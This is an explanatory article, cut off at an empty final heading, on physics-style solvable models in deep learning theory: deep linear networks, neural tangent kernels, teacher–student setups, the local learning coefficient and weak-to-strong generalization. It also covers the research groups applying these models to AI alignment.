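# Solvable models from physics in deep learning theory for AI alignment

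## What solvable models are and why alignment researchers use them

In deep learning theory, a solvable model is a simplified learning system whose training or final error a theorist can calculate exactly, sometimes only in a limit such as infinitely many neurons. The networks in today's AI systems are too complicated for such calculations, so theorists simplify a network until the mathematics is manageable, work out how the simplified version learns, and then look for the same behaviour in real networks. The method comes from physics, and many of the people who use it trained as physicists. In 2025 and 2026, a small number of researchers also took it up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

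### Weights, loss and gradient flow

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The first layer multiplies x by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation such as replacing every negative value with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own table. Theorists write the whole function as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights.

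Training is the search for good weights. A developer collects examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and chooses a loss L(θ), a single number for how badly the network does on them. A common choice adds up the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent then improves them in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

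The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves in the opposite direction. The learning rate η controls how large the steps are.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that deep learning exposes its own "equations of motion", and that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because the weights influence one another's changes, there may be hundreds of billions of them, and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to write down.

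Theorists usually begin by letting the steps shrink towards zero. Training then becomes a smooth motion, called gradient flow, which obeys a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

The simplest example is a model f = wx with one weight w and one training example, with input 1 and desired output a. With the loss ½(a − w)², gradient flow gives dw/dt = a − w, and the solution is w(t) = a + (w(0) − a)e⁻ᵗ. The gap between w and a shrinks exponentially. The model is "solvable" in the sense that this formula gives the weight at any time without running the training.

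Adding a second weight after the first gives f = w₂w₁x. The equation for the first weight becomes dw₁/dt = w₂(a − w₂w₁), and the equation for the second is the same with w₁ and w₂ swapped. Each weight's rate of change now depends on the other weight, so if both start close to zero, both barely move for a while. These equations can still be solved exactly, but with more layers, nonlinear operations and realistic data, exact solutions soon become unavailable.

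### What physicists get from simple models

Zdeborová (2023) observes in *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models* that theoretical physics often advances through solvable synthetic models. The best-known is the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring whose restoring force grows in proportion to its displacement. Few real objects fit that description exactly, but almost anything resting in a stable position behaves like an oscillator when nudged slightly, because a smooth energy curve is close to a parabola near its minimum.

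The Ising model is a grid of magnets, each pointing up or down, with a lower energy when neighbours point the same way. It is cruder than any real magnet, but Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional version in 1944 showed that its magnets line up below a sharply defined temperature. Physicists later found that some real magnets and fluids near such a transition follow the same scaling laws as an Ising model of the same dimension.

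Physicists came to accept the oscillator and the Ising model for different reasons. The oscillator is an approximation with a known range of validity, since its error stays small when the displacement is small. The Ising model had no such argument at first, and it took experiments and a lot of later theoretical work to show which of its properties survive in real materials. Simon and colleagues compare both models to the solvable models of deep learning, which raises the question of which kind of support each network model has.

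### Two ways to make a network linear

One way to simplify a network is to remove the nonlinear operations between layers. This leaves a deep linear network, which only multiplies matrices:

f(x; θ) = Wₙ ⋯ W₂W₁x, with n ≥ 2

A deep linear network's output is linear in the input x. Its layers multiply into a single matrix, so however many it has, the trained network can only compute functions that ordinary linear regression could also compute. But the equations of motion for its training are nonlinear, because the weights multiply one another as in the two-weight example. Simon and colleagues list several behaviors that deep linear networks share with ordinary deep networks, including abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the initial weights. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found the classic exact solution in 2013, in which the network learns the strongest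 input–output patterns in its data first.

The other way keeps the nonlinear operations and simplifies the dependence on the weights. Call the initial weights θ₀. If training never moves the weights far from θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This linearized network can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ, and its training depends on the data only through one function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

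K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

To see what the kernel does, take the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and apply gradient flow. The output at any input x then changes according to

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Each training example xᵢ changes the output at x at a rate proportional to its own remaining error multiplied by K(x, xᵢ). The architecture and initial weights determine this kernel, which in effect measures the similarity between inputs. The kernel stays fixed in the linearized network, so the equation is of the same kind as in the one-weight example, but its solution has many exponentials instead of one. Theorists can also predict the error on new data if they account for the structure of the inputs.

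A random feature network gives the same simplification without approximation. It has two layers, and the first is random and frozen. Training therefore adjusts only the output weights, and the network's output is linear in these weights.

The neural tangent kernel closely resembles the harmonic oscillator, since both come from truncating a Taylor expansion and both are accurate while the system stays close to the point of expansion. Deep linear networks have no comparable guarantee in general, because removing the nonlinear operations is a large change to a network. The case for studying them has to rest on experiments that find the same behaviour in nonlinear networks.

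### Lazy and rich training

How far a network's weights move during training depends on seemingly minor choices, such as the scale of its output. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. They multiply the student's output by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move.

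A large multiplier turns a tiny change in the weights into a large change in the output, so the student fits the data while its weights barely move. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and the linearized description holds here. In the rich regime, the weights must move further, and the internal features (the quantities that the hidden neurons compute) change substantially. Simon and colleagues compare this to the difference between elastic and plastic deformation, where a material keeps its internal structure under a small force but not under a large one.

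The same split appears in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Training is lazy if the scale of the final layer's weights shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and rich if it shrinks as one over the width, because the other weights then have to change more to compensate.

The most complete theory covers the lazy regime, where a network's internal features stay almost as random as they were at the start, so it explains little about how meaningful features arise. It also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. Lazy training is still relevant in practice, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to some purpose, takes place close to this linearized regime. For models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, theorists have solved a growing number of special cases but have no general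 framework.

### The physicists and the alignment researchers

Physicists were studying learning long before deep networks worked well. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network, closely related mathematically to the Ising model, that stores memories as low-energy states. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner worked out how much of the space of possible weights would let a simple network store a given number of patterns, and used this to calculate how many it can store.

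Most researchers working in this tradition do not work on alignment. The largest organised effort is probably the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which began in August 2025 under Ganguli, one of the three researchers who solved the deep linear network. The Simons Foundation offers its collaborations up to $2 million a year for an initial four years. Its announcement describes finding the fundamental principles that make AI work and treating AI as a complex physical system, but does not mention safety.

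Alignment researchers have a different motive. *Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious AI Safety*, Safe AI Germany's announcement of a talk in June 2026, says the research is needed to avoid existential risks from superintelligent but misaligned systems. The speaker, Ari Brill, works at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), the organisation at the centre of this effort. PrincInt was formerly called PIBBSS, according to *Introducing PIRAMID*, the launch post for its research division.

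Under its old name, it joined Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in networks during training, as a partner in the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge. Apart Research ran this hackathon from 25 to 27 July 2025, online and at several local sites, to bring physicists into safety research. Prizes totalled $2,000. The mentors included Daniel Kunin and Eric Michaud, who later co-wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* with twelve others. The organisers asked participants to consider when linear approximations can be trusted and when a toy model stops applying.

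PrincInt held a first workshop in October 2025 and a second from 13 to 17 April 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The effort borrows heavily from academic physics. The speakers at *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* (2026) included Haim Sompolinsky, Cengiz Pehlevan (also a member of the Simons Collaboration), Zohar Ringel, Kunin and Jamie Simon. The organisers noticed afterwards that many participants knew only part of the safety literature.

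The workshop supported a research agenda called Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability, or PIAMI. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by identifying the internal parts that produce its behaviour, and the "ambitious" version aims for a complete explanation. PrincInt's research division, PIRAMID, has one team each for learning theory, interpretability tools and models of data. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders. *PIAMI Roadmap* surveys the agenda's open problems. One of them, familiar to anyone who builds solvable models, is whether theorists can find idealized models of data that are rich enough to resemble real data but simple enough to yield numbers.

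*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed statement of the agenda so far. Half of its twelve authors work at PrincInt. The paper proposes borrowing renormalization, a procedure physicists use to describe a system at ever coarser resolution. They average over the finest details, rescale what is left, and repeat, to see which quantities still matter. The paper gives the example of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into a long list of candidate features. When researchers enlarge the autoencoder, a single "scientist" feature may split into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The analyst's settings currently determine how fine the list is. Greenspan and colleagues want the network's own structure to determine this, with a bound on how much the discarded detail can matter. The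 paper is a plan and does not derive the bound, nor does it claim that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense.

Few others in alignment have followed. In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to Simon and colleagues, LawrenceC estimated that all but three or four groups in the independent safety field had given up on a theory of deep learning long ago.

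### The case for theory in safety work

Researchers who persist with solvable models argue first that safety requires predictions about training. In Imbue's interview *Learning Mechanics*, Kunin compared AI developers with civil engineers. Engineers design a bridge directly and have a theory of when bridges fall, whereas developers choose the data, architecture and training procedure, and find it hard to predict how those choices will affect the resulting model. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, made a similar comparison with steam engines, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the machine. *Introducing PIRAMID* adds that tools tuned to today's models may fail on future models with other architectures or hidden strategies, while tools based on general principles of learning are more likely to keep working.

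These comparisons explain why a theory would be valuable. They are no evidence that one is within reach.

The second argument concerns the word "feature", which interpretability researchers use constantly without an agreed definition. They commonly assume that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, that only a few are active at once, that they sit in identifiable parts of the network, and that complex ones are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues think that a mathematical theory could establish when each assumption holds, ideally by deriving it from the data and the training dynamics. Solvable models are most useful here because the theorist knows what there was to learn and how the weights came to encode it, and can check whether a proposed definition picks out that structure. Brill's team at PIRAMID is pursuing a similar goal with synthetic datasets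 whose hierarchy of features is known from the start, so that researchers can see whether an interpretability tool succeeds or fails.

Sparse autoencoders are a partial precedent for using solvable models. Greenspan and colleagues recount that the method grew out of a hypothesis about how networks represent features, which researchers tested in a toy setting before scaling the method up. But that setting consisted largely of small networks trained on a computer, so the example supports using simple models more than it supports the extra effort of solving them exactly.

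Simon, Kunin and their co-authors call the wider programme "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on the branches of mechanics in physics. Safety is one of their three reasons for pursuing it, along with scientific curiosity and better engineering. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could supply the variables to describe it with. They expect much of the benefit to come through interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Simon told Imbue that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

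In this analogy, learning mechanics is the level of study furthest from goals and behaviour, which are mostly what alignment is about. The two communities also want different things from a theory. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, in keeping with statistical physics, while Greenspan and colleagues put worst-case guarantees in their title. A safety team worried about one disastrous action in a million needs to know about the exceptions, which even an exactly correct formula for the average loss may not describe.

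## The exact solution for deep linear networks

The two-weight network f = w₂w₁x learns a single number. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a linear network with thousands of weights can behave like a collection of these two-weight networks, each learning one pattern in the data at its own rate. They wanted to explain why deep networks often make little visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, and what determines how long the delay lasts.

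### From weights to modes

Their network has one hidden layer, so its output is W₂W₁x. With a squared-error loss, the gradient depends on the training data only through two tables of numbers: the correlations among the inputs, and the correlations between inputs and desired outputs, C = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Saxe and colleagues simplify the first by assuming whitened inputs. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that makes the inputs uncorrelated and equally variable. Gradient flow then gives

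τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate, and t counts passes through the training data. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the weights stop changing when W₂W₁ equals C.

A singular value decomposition splits C into separate modes:

C = s₁q₁v₁ᵀ + s₂q₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern q across the outputs, and its singular value s is its strength. The patterns of different modes are perpendicular. An example adapted from *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, the summary of Saxe's doctoral thesis, has four inputs (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and seven outputs (grows, moves, has roots, flies, swims, has leaves, has petals). The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, represents the properties of an average item. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two modes of strength 1 separate the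 canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

From a random start, the modes interfere with one another because their weights overlap in the hidden layer. Some terms in the equations make a mode's incoming and outgoing weights grow together, while others push the weights of different modes apart. Saxe and colleagues could not solve these equations in general, so they chose starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others. The interference terms are then exactly zero throughout training.

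### The learning curve of one mode

Two numbers now describe each mode: a, the weight from its input pattern to its hidden direction, and b, the weight from there to its output pattern. They obey the equations of the two-weight network:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² − b² never changes during training. This is a conservation law of the kind that Noether's theorem derives from symmetries. The symmetry here is that doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output unchanged.

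The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, from 0 for nothing to s for everything. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Small random weights make a and b nearly equal at the start, so Saxe and colleagues set a = b, which turns a² + b² into 2u:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Its solution from a starting value u₀ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

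u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

A mode takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small value ε to within ε of s. Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, a mode twice as strong takes half as long to learn.

The table gives the times for three modes with τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, and compares them with those for a linear network that has only one layer of weights.

| Strength s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Half learned, one layer |
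|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 6.64 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 0.69 |

The two-layer network learns 90% of each mode before it reaches 10% of the next, so its loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. In the one-layer network, each mode obeys τ dw/dt = s − w, and all three are half learned at about t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second layer creates the order because it multiplies each mode's speed by the mode's own weights, which are tiny at first and grow faster when s is large. A one-layer network can also learn some directions early if the inputs vary more along them, but the inputs here are whitened, so the staged order in this example comes from depth alone.

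Smaller initial weights, and so a smaller u₀, lengthen the wait before each rise but barely change how long the rise takes, which makes the steps sharper. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes.

### The test in a nonlinear network

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. They generated the features with a five-level binary tree. Each feature's value passes down from the root and flips with probability 0.1 along the way, so patterns on nearby branches have similar features. The formula's curves were close to those of a simulated linear network that started from small random weights instead of the special starting point, and reasonably close to those of a network with a tanh nonlinearity, which flattens large values. Both simulated networks learned the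 modes in the predicted order.

This was a favourable test because the inputs satisfied the whitening assumption exactly and a linear network could solve the task perfectly. The tanh function is also nearly linear around zero, and small weights keep its inputs in that range early in training. Saxe and colleagues wrote that the match is "likely to be problem dependent", and that their solutions should lose accuracy once a network becomes strongly nonlinear.

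### Very deep networks

For L layers of weights that start equally strong, the equation for one mode becomes

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

Setting L = 1 gives the one-layer equation and L = 2 the logistic one. The factor L alone would make a very deep network learn almost instantly, but gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and the largest stable step shrinks roughly as 1/L. With both effects included, Saxe and colleagues found that even an infinitely deep network needs only a finite number of extra iterations. This number is inversely proportional to the initial strength of the mode, so starting with modes of strength near one keeps it small.

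They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input and output). For each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that trained fastest. From the special starting point, the number of iterations needed for training levelled off as depth grew.

The usual random initialization draws each entry of a layer's weight matrix independently from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that a signal keeps its length on average. Deeper networks initialized this way still took longer to train, because a product of many random matrices like these stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks nearly all the others. A random orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so a product of them preserves every length exactly. When Saxe and colleagues initialized each layer with a random orthogonal matrix, learning time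 no longer grew with depth.

Saxe and colleagues also applied the idea to tanh networks of 100 layers with 1,000 neurons each. At a particular scale of the weights, known as the edge of chaos, error signals in a sizeable share of directions passed through all the layers without exploding or vanishing. They calculated this for untrained networks, so the result describes how well error signals travel at the start of training but does not show how the networks would learn. They also noted that the choice of initialization made only a modest difference at the depths then common in applications, about six layers.

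### Relaxing the assumptions

The 2013 solution requires whitened inputs, a special starting point and no nonlinearity. Later work has loosened these conditions, mostly one at a time.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer networks whose layers start with different overall strengths. Their condition is a matrix version of the conservation law, in which a² − b² has the same value c for every mode. The modes need not start in separate hidden directions. The effect of c is easiest to see for a single mode, because (a² + b²)² = c² + 4u², and therefore

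τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u)

With c = 0 this is the logistic equation. If c is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and all modes approach their final values exponentially at the same rate. Increasing c from zero therefore moves the network from rich to lazy training, and the modes are no longer learned in stages. Dominé and colleagues prove that a standard initialization approaches their condition in very wide networks. Their solution is more general than earlier ones, but it does not cover every initialization, and it still requires whitened inputs, two layers and a hidden layer of one particular width.

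*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) explains why the 2013 curves fit simulations that started from random directions, with overlapping modes. It covers networks whose input, hidden and output layers all grow large together. Training from very small weights has two phases. First, the network's directions turn towards the modes of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. This weight alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment, brings the random start close to the special start that the 2013 solution assumes. The modes gain strength in the network only later, and a mode with strength s in the data does so after a time proportional to 1/s, as in the 2013 formula.

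With a few modes, the loss falls in steps. In the large networks that Martin and colleagues analyse, the mode strengths are so closely spaced that the steps merge, and learning moves continuously from strong modes to weak ones. A network can therefore learn in stages while its loss falls smoothly, and it can also change a good deal internally while the loss stays flat. These results also assume whitened inputs, although Martin and colleagues expect the directions to turn early even without whitening.

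*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adds the ReLU nonlinearity back to the network. A ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero, so for any one input a ReLU network is a linear network with some neurons switched off. If the set of active neurons for each input stays fixed during training, and there are only a few such sets across all inputs, the network amounts to a few linear pathways, and the mathematics of modes applies to each.

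In one of Jarvis and colleagues' tasks, a network can separate four data points with either a flat or a nonlinear boundary. A parameter Δ sets how widely the flat boundary separates the points. They calculated how fast a network would learn each solution and found that it would learn the nonlinear one faster when Δ is below √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons followed the faster solution, so below that threshold they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a flat one would have worked.

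In a larger task, the network had to report an object's properties in three contexts. It developed one pathway active in all three and others each active in two, rather than separate neurons for each context, because sharing neurons made learning faster. For interpretability, this means a neuron that responds in several contexts may still be part of an orderly structure. The method is limited because someone has to find the switching pattern, and a network with very many patterns is no easier to understand as pathways than as neurons. With a second hidden layer, the timing also varied between runs and the match was less close.

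### A known answer for the local learning coefficient

Alignment researchers have also used deep linear networks to test a method for estimating the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity. They track the coefficient during training because changes in it have coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Timaeus has led the application of this theory to alignment. According to *Resolution fka Sequent* (2026), Timaeus's founders have since joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new organisation, Resolution.

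The definition starts from a count of good solutions. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a trained solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2. For one mode of a linear network the loss is proportional to (s − ab)², and every pair with ab = s is perfect. The good settings form a thin strip along a curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 although there are two weights. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

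For realistic networks nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights w*, let the weights wander nearby under random noise and a pull towards low loss, and record how far the loss L rises on average:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average L − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples. The usual sampler saves time by computing each step from a small batch of data, but this removes the mathematical guarantee that the estimate is correct. Researchers can check the estimates on deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient.

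Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 layers and up to 3,000 neurons per layer. They reduced the rank of some weight matrices at random, which makes the networks simpler than full-rank networks of the same size, and created 100,000 or a million training examples for each network. In the 545 reported experiments, the estimates of the local learning coefficient closely followed the theoretical values at every size. Some further runs failed when the sampler became unstable.

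They also followed the estimate while a linear network learned a task with five modes. It rose each time the loss dropped to a new plateau, matching the stages of learning that the 2013 theory describes. The loss already showed these stages, but the hope is that the coefficient will also reveal changes that the loss does not.

The comparison had a flaw that Furman and Lau partly acknowledged. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, but they measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one, where the true value could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing solutions whose own coefficient they could compute, and then compared five samplers. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the sampler Furman and Lau had used, diverged in a significant fraction of runs at the step sizes where its average error was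 near zero. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, stayed accurate over a wider range of settings but overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test those solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

The case for using the instrument on language models is less direct. *Timaeus in 2024* reports that the group had scaled techniques from singular learning theory to models with billions of parameters, far more than the largest linear networks in these tests. Furman and Lau cautioned that accuracy in linear networks does not establish accuracy in nonlinear ones, whose exact values cannot be computed without new mathematics. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested both samplers on a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training and failed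 conspicuously when they set the step size too high, whereas the older sampler could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning. They had no exact value to compare against, so they could judge the estimates only by their stability.

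## Teacher–student models and two alignment problems

In the teacher–student setup, one network, the teacher, labels random inputs with its own outputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Because theorists choose the teacher's weights, they can measure how close the student's weights are to the teacher's, as well as how often the student errs. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) review this line of work in *Neural networks*. Alignment researchers have become interested in it because two of their problems also involve one network learning from another.

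### Order parameters

The simplest teacher and student are perceptrons. A perceptron is a single neuron that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum w·x. If the N inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers, the student's error rate on new inputs depends on its N weights only through the overlap

R = w·w* / (|w||w*|)

where w is the student's weight vector and w* the teacher's. R is the cosine of the angle between them. In the plane that contains both vectors, a random input is equally likely to point in any direction, and the perceptrons disagree when it falls into one of the two wedges between their decision boundaries. Each wedge covers an angle of arccos(R) out of a full circle of 2π, so

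error = arccos(R)/π

The student errs on 50% of inputs at R = 0, which is no better than chance, 14% at R = 0.9 and 4.5% at R = 0.99. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) derive the corresponding formula for inputs that are correlated with one another.

Physicists call a summary number like R an order parameter. Another example is the magnetization of the Ising model, which is the average direction of its magnets. Order parameters become predictable when N is very large, because random fluctuations average out. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to N, almost every random training set leads to the same R. Theorists can then calculate the whole learning curve from equations for a few order parameters.

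### Plateaus and specialization

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla applied the method to networks with any number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped function, and the network adds up the results. The student sees each example once and takes one gradient step on it. The order parameters are now the overlaps between each student neuron and each teacher neuron, and those among the student neurons, including each neuron's overlap with itself. If the student and teacher have three hidden neurons each, there are nine overlaps of the first kind and six of the second, so fifteen in total, however many inputs there are. In the limit of large N, these overlaps obey differential equations, and the student's error is an explicit function of them.

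In the solution, the error drops quickly at first and then stays on a long plateau, because all three student neurons have become alike. In the limit of small learning rates, each has the same overlap of 1/√15 ≈ 0.26 with every teacher neuron, so each approximates a blend of all three. This state is unstable, so tiny differences left over from the random starting weights grow until each student neuron matches a different teacher neuron, and the error then falls to zero. Saad and Solla call this specialization. They found that the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate and also depends on how uneven the starting weights are.

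Deep linear networks also have plateaus, which last until a mode's weights have grown from near zero. In Saad and Solla's network, the weights start at an ordinary size, and progress stalls because the neurons are interchangeable. A plateau in a loss curve could therefore have either cause.

Specialization can also depend on the amount of data. Gabrié and colleagues report that below a critical number of examples per input, even the best possible student does not specialize, and its predictions are no better than a linear model's. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) extends the calculation to very wide networks and finds that, beyond the transition to specialization, networks with ten and a million hidden neurons have the same learning curve. Gabrié and colleagues also describe students with more hidden neurons than the teacher. If such a student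 trains its output weights as well, several of its neurons can learn the same teacher neuron, and averaging them lowers the error. A search for one student neuron per teacher neuron would then fail, even though the student has learned the task well.

### Supervising a stronger model

So far the teacher has been right by definition. The first alignment problem concerns a teacher that makes mistakes.

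Developers commonly align language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reinforces the outputs that people rate highly. This requires people who can tell good outputs from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or honesty. They hoped that such a model would already be able to distinguish safe code from unsafe code, and that flawed supervision would be enough to elicit this ability.

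They could not test this with superhuman models, so they replaced the human with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An extra loss term that rewarded confident predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training. OpenAI's project summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, reports that stopping training at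 the best moment also showed some promise.

These models are now several generations old, but the experiment gave the effect its name and raised a question for theorists. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it is not obvious why it should end up more accurate than the teacher.

### Copying the signal before the errors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in about the simplest model available. The teacher and student are both random feature networks, and the student is stronger only because it has far more neurons. The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels, so its only limitation is its small size. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs by gradient flow, with its trained weights starting at zero.

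The student's output after time t, in the limit of infinite width, is

student(x) = Σᵢ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) cᵢ eᵢ(x)

Here the eᵢ are fixed patterns over the inputs, cᵢ is the amount of each pattern in the teacher's output, and ψᵢ is how fast the student learns it. The student learns simpler patterns faster. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, each pattern has a degree, which is 1 for linear functions, 2 for quadratic ones, and so on. Each further degree takes roughly d times as long to learn, so with d = 100 the student learns linear patterns about a hundred times faster than quadratic ones.

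Suppose the target is a single linear pattern f* of unit size, meaning that its average square is 1, and the teacher's error is 0.1. The teacher is the best fit that its few neurons allow, and a short calculation shows that its output must have the form

teacher = 0.9 f* + r

where r is a mistake uncorrelated with the target, with an average square of 0.09. The missing tenth of f* contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and r contributes the other 0.09. Most of r consists of complicated patterns, because the teacher has too few neurons to cancel them. The student therefore picks up 0.9 f* long before it picks up r. If training stops in between, the student's error is close to 0.01. If training continues forever, the student acquires r as well and simply reproduces the teacher, with an error of 0.1.

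The gain is limited because every factor in the student's formula is at most one. The student can therefore drop patterns from the teacher's output but cannot restore the missing tenth of the target. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) use formulas for the two errors to show that, for any target of unit size, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the teacher's.

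It took longer to prove that a student can reach the limit. Medvedev and colleagues had proved that the student's error can be about the square of the teacher's only for linear networks. For ReLU networks, they guaranteed only the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49. Oliveira and Paquette obtained the full square for ReLU networks in October 2026, for targets of a single degree and a well-chosen stopping time. With 100 input dimensions, a target of degree 1 and a teacher of 1,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, their formulas give an error of about 100/1,000 = 0.1 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student. The earlier guarantee would give the student an error of about 0.03. A teacher with far fewer than 100 neurons learns almost nothing about this target, so the student has nothing to improve on.

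The ReLU result depends on an assumption called Gaussian universality. The outputs of the random neurons are not Gaussian, but Oliveira and Paquette assume that in high dimensions the errors are the same as if they were. Their simulations agree closely with the resulting formulas.

The recipe is harder to use when the target mixes several degrees, because the best stopping time for one degree may be wrong for another, and the gain can fall short of the square. The stopping time also depends on the target's degree, which a supervisor without the correct answers would not normally know.

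### Rival explanations

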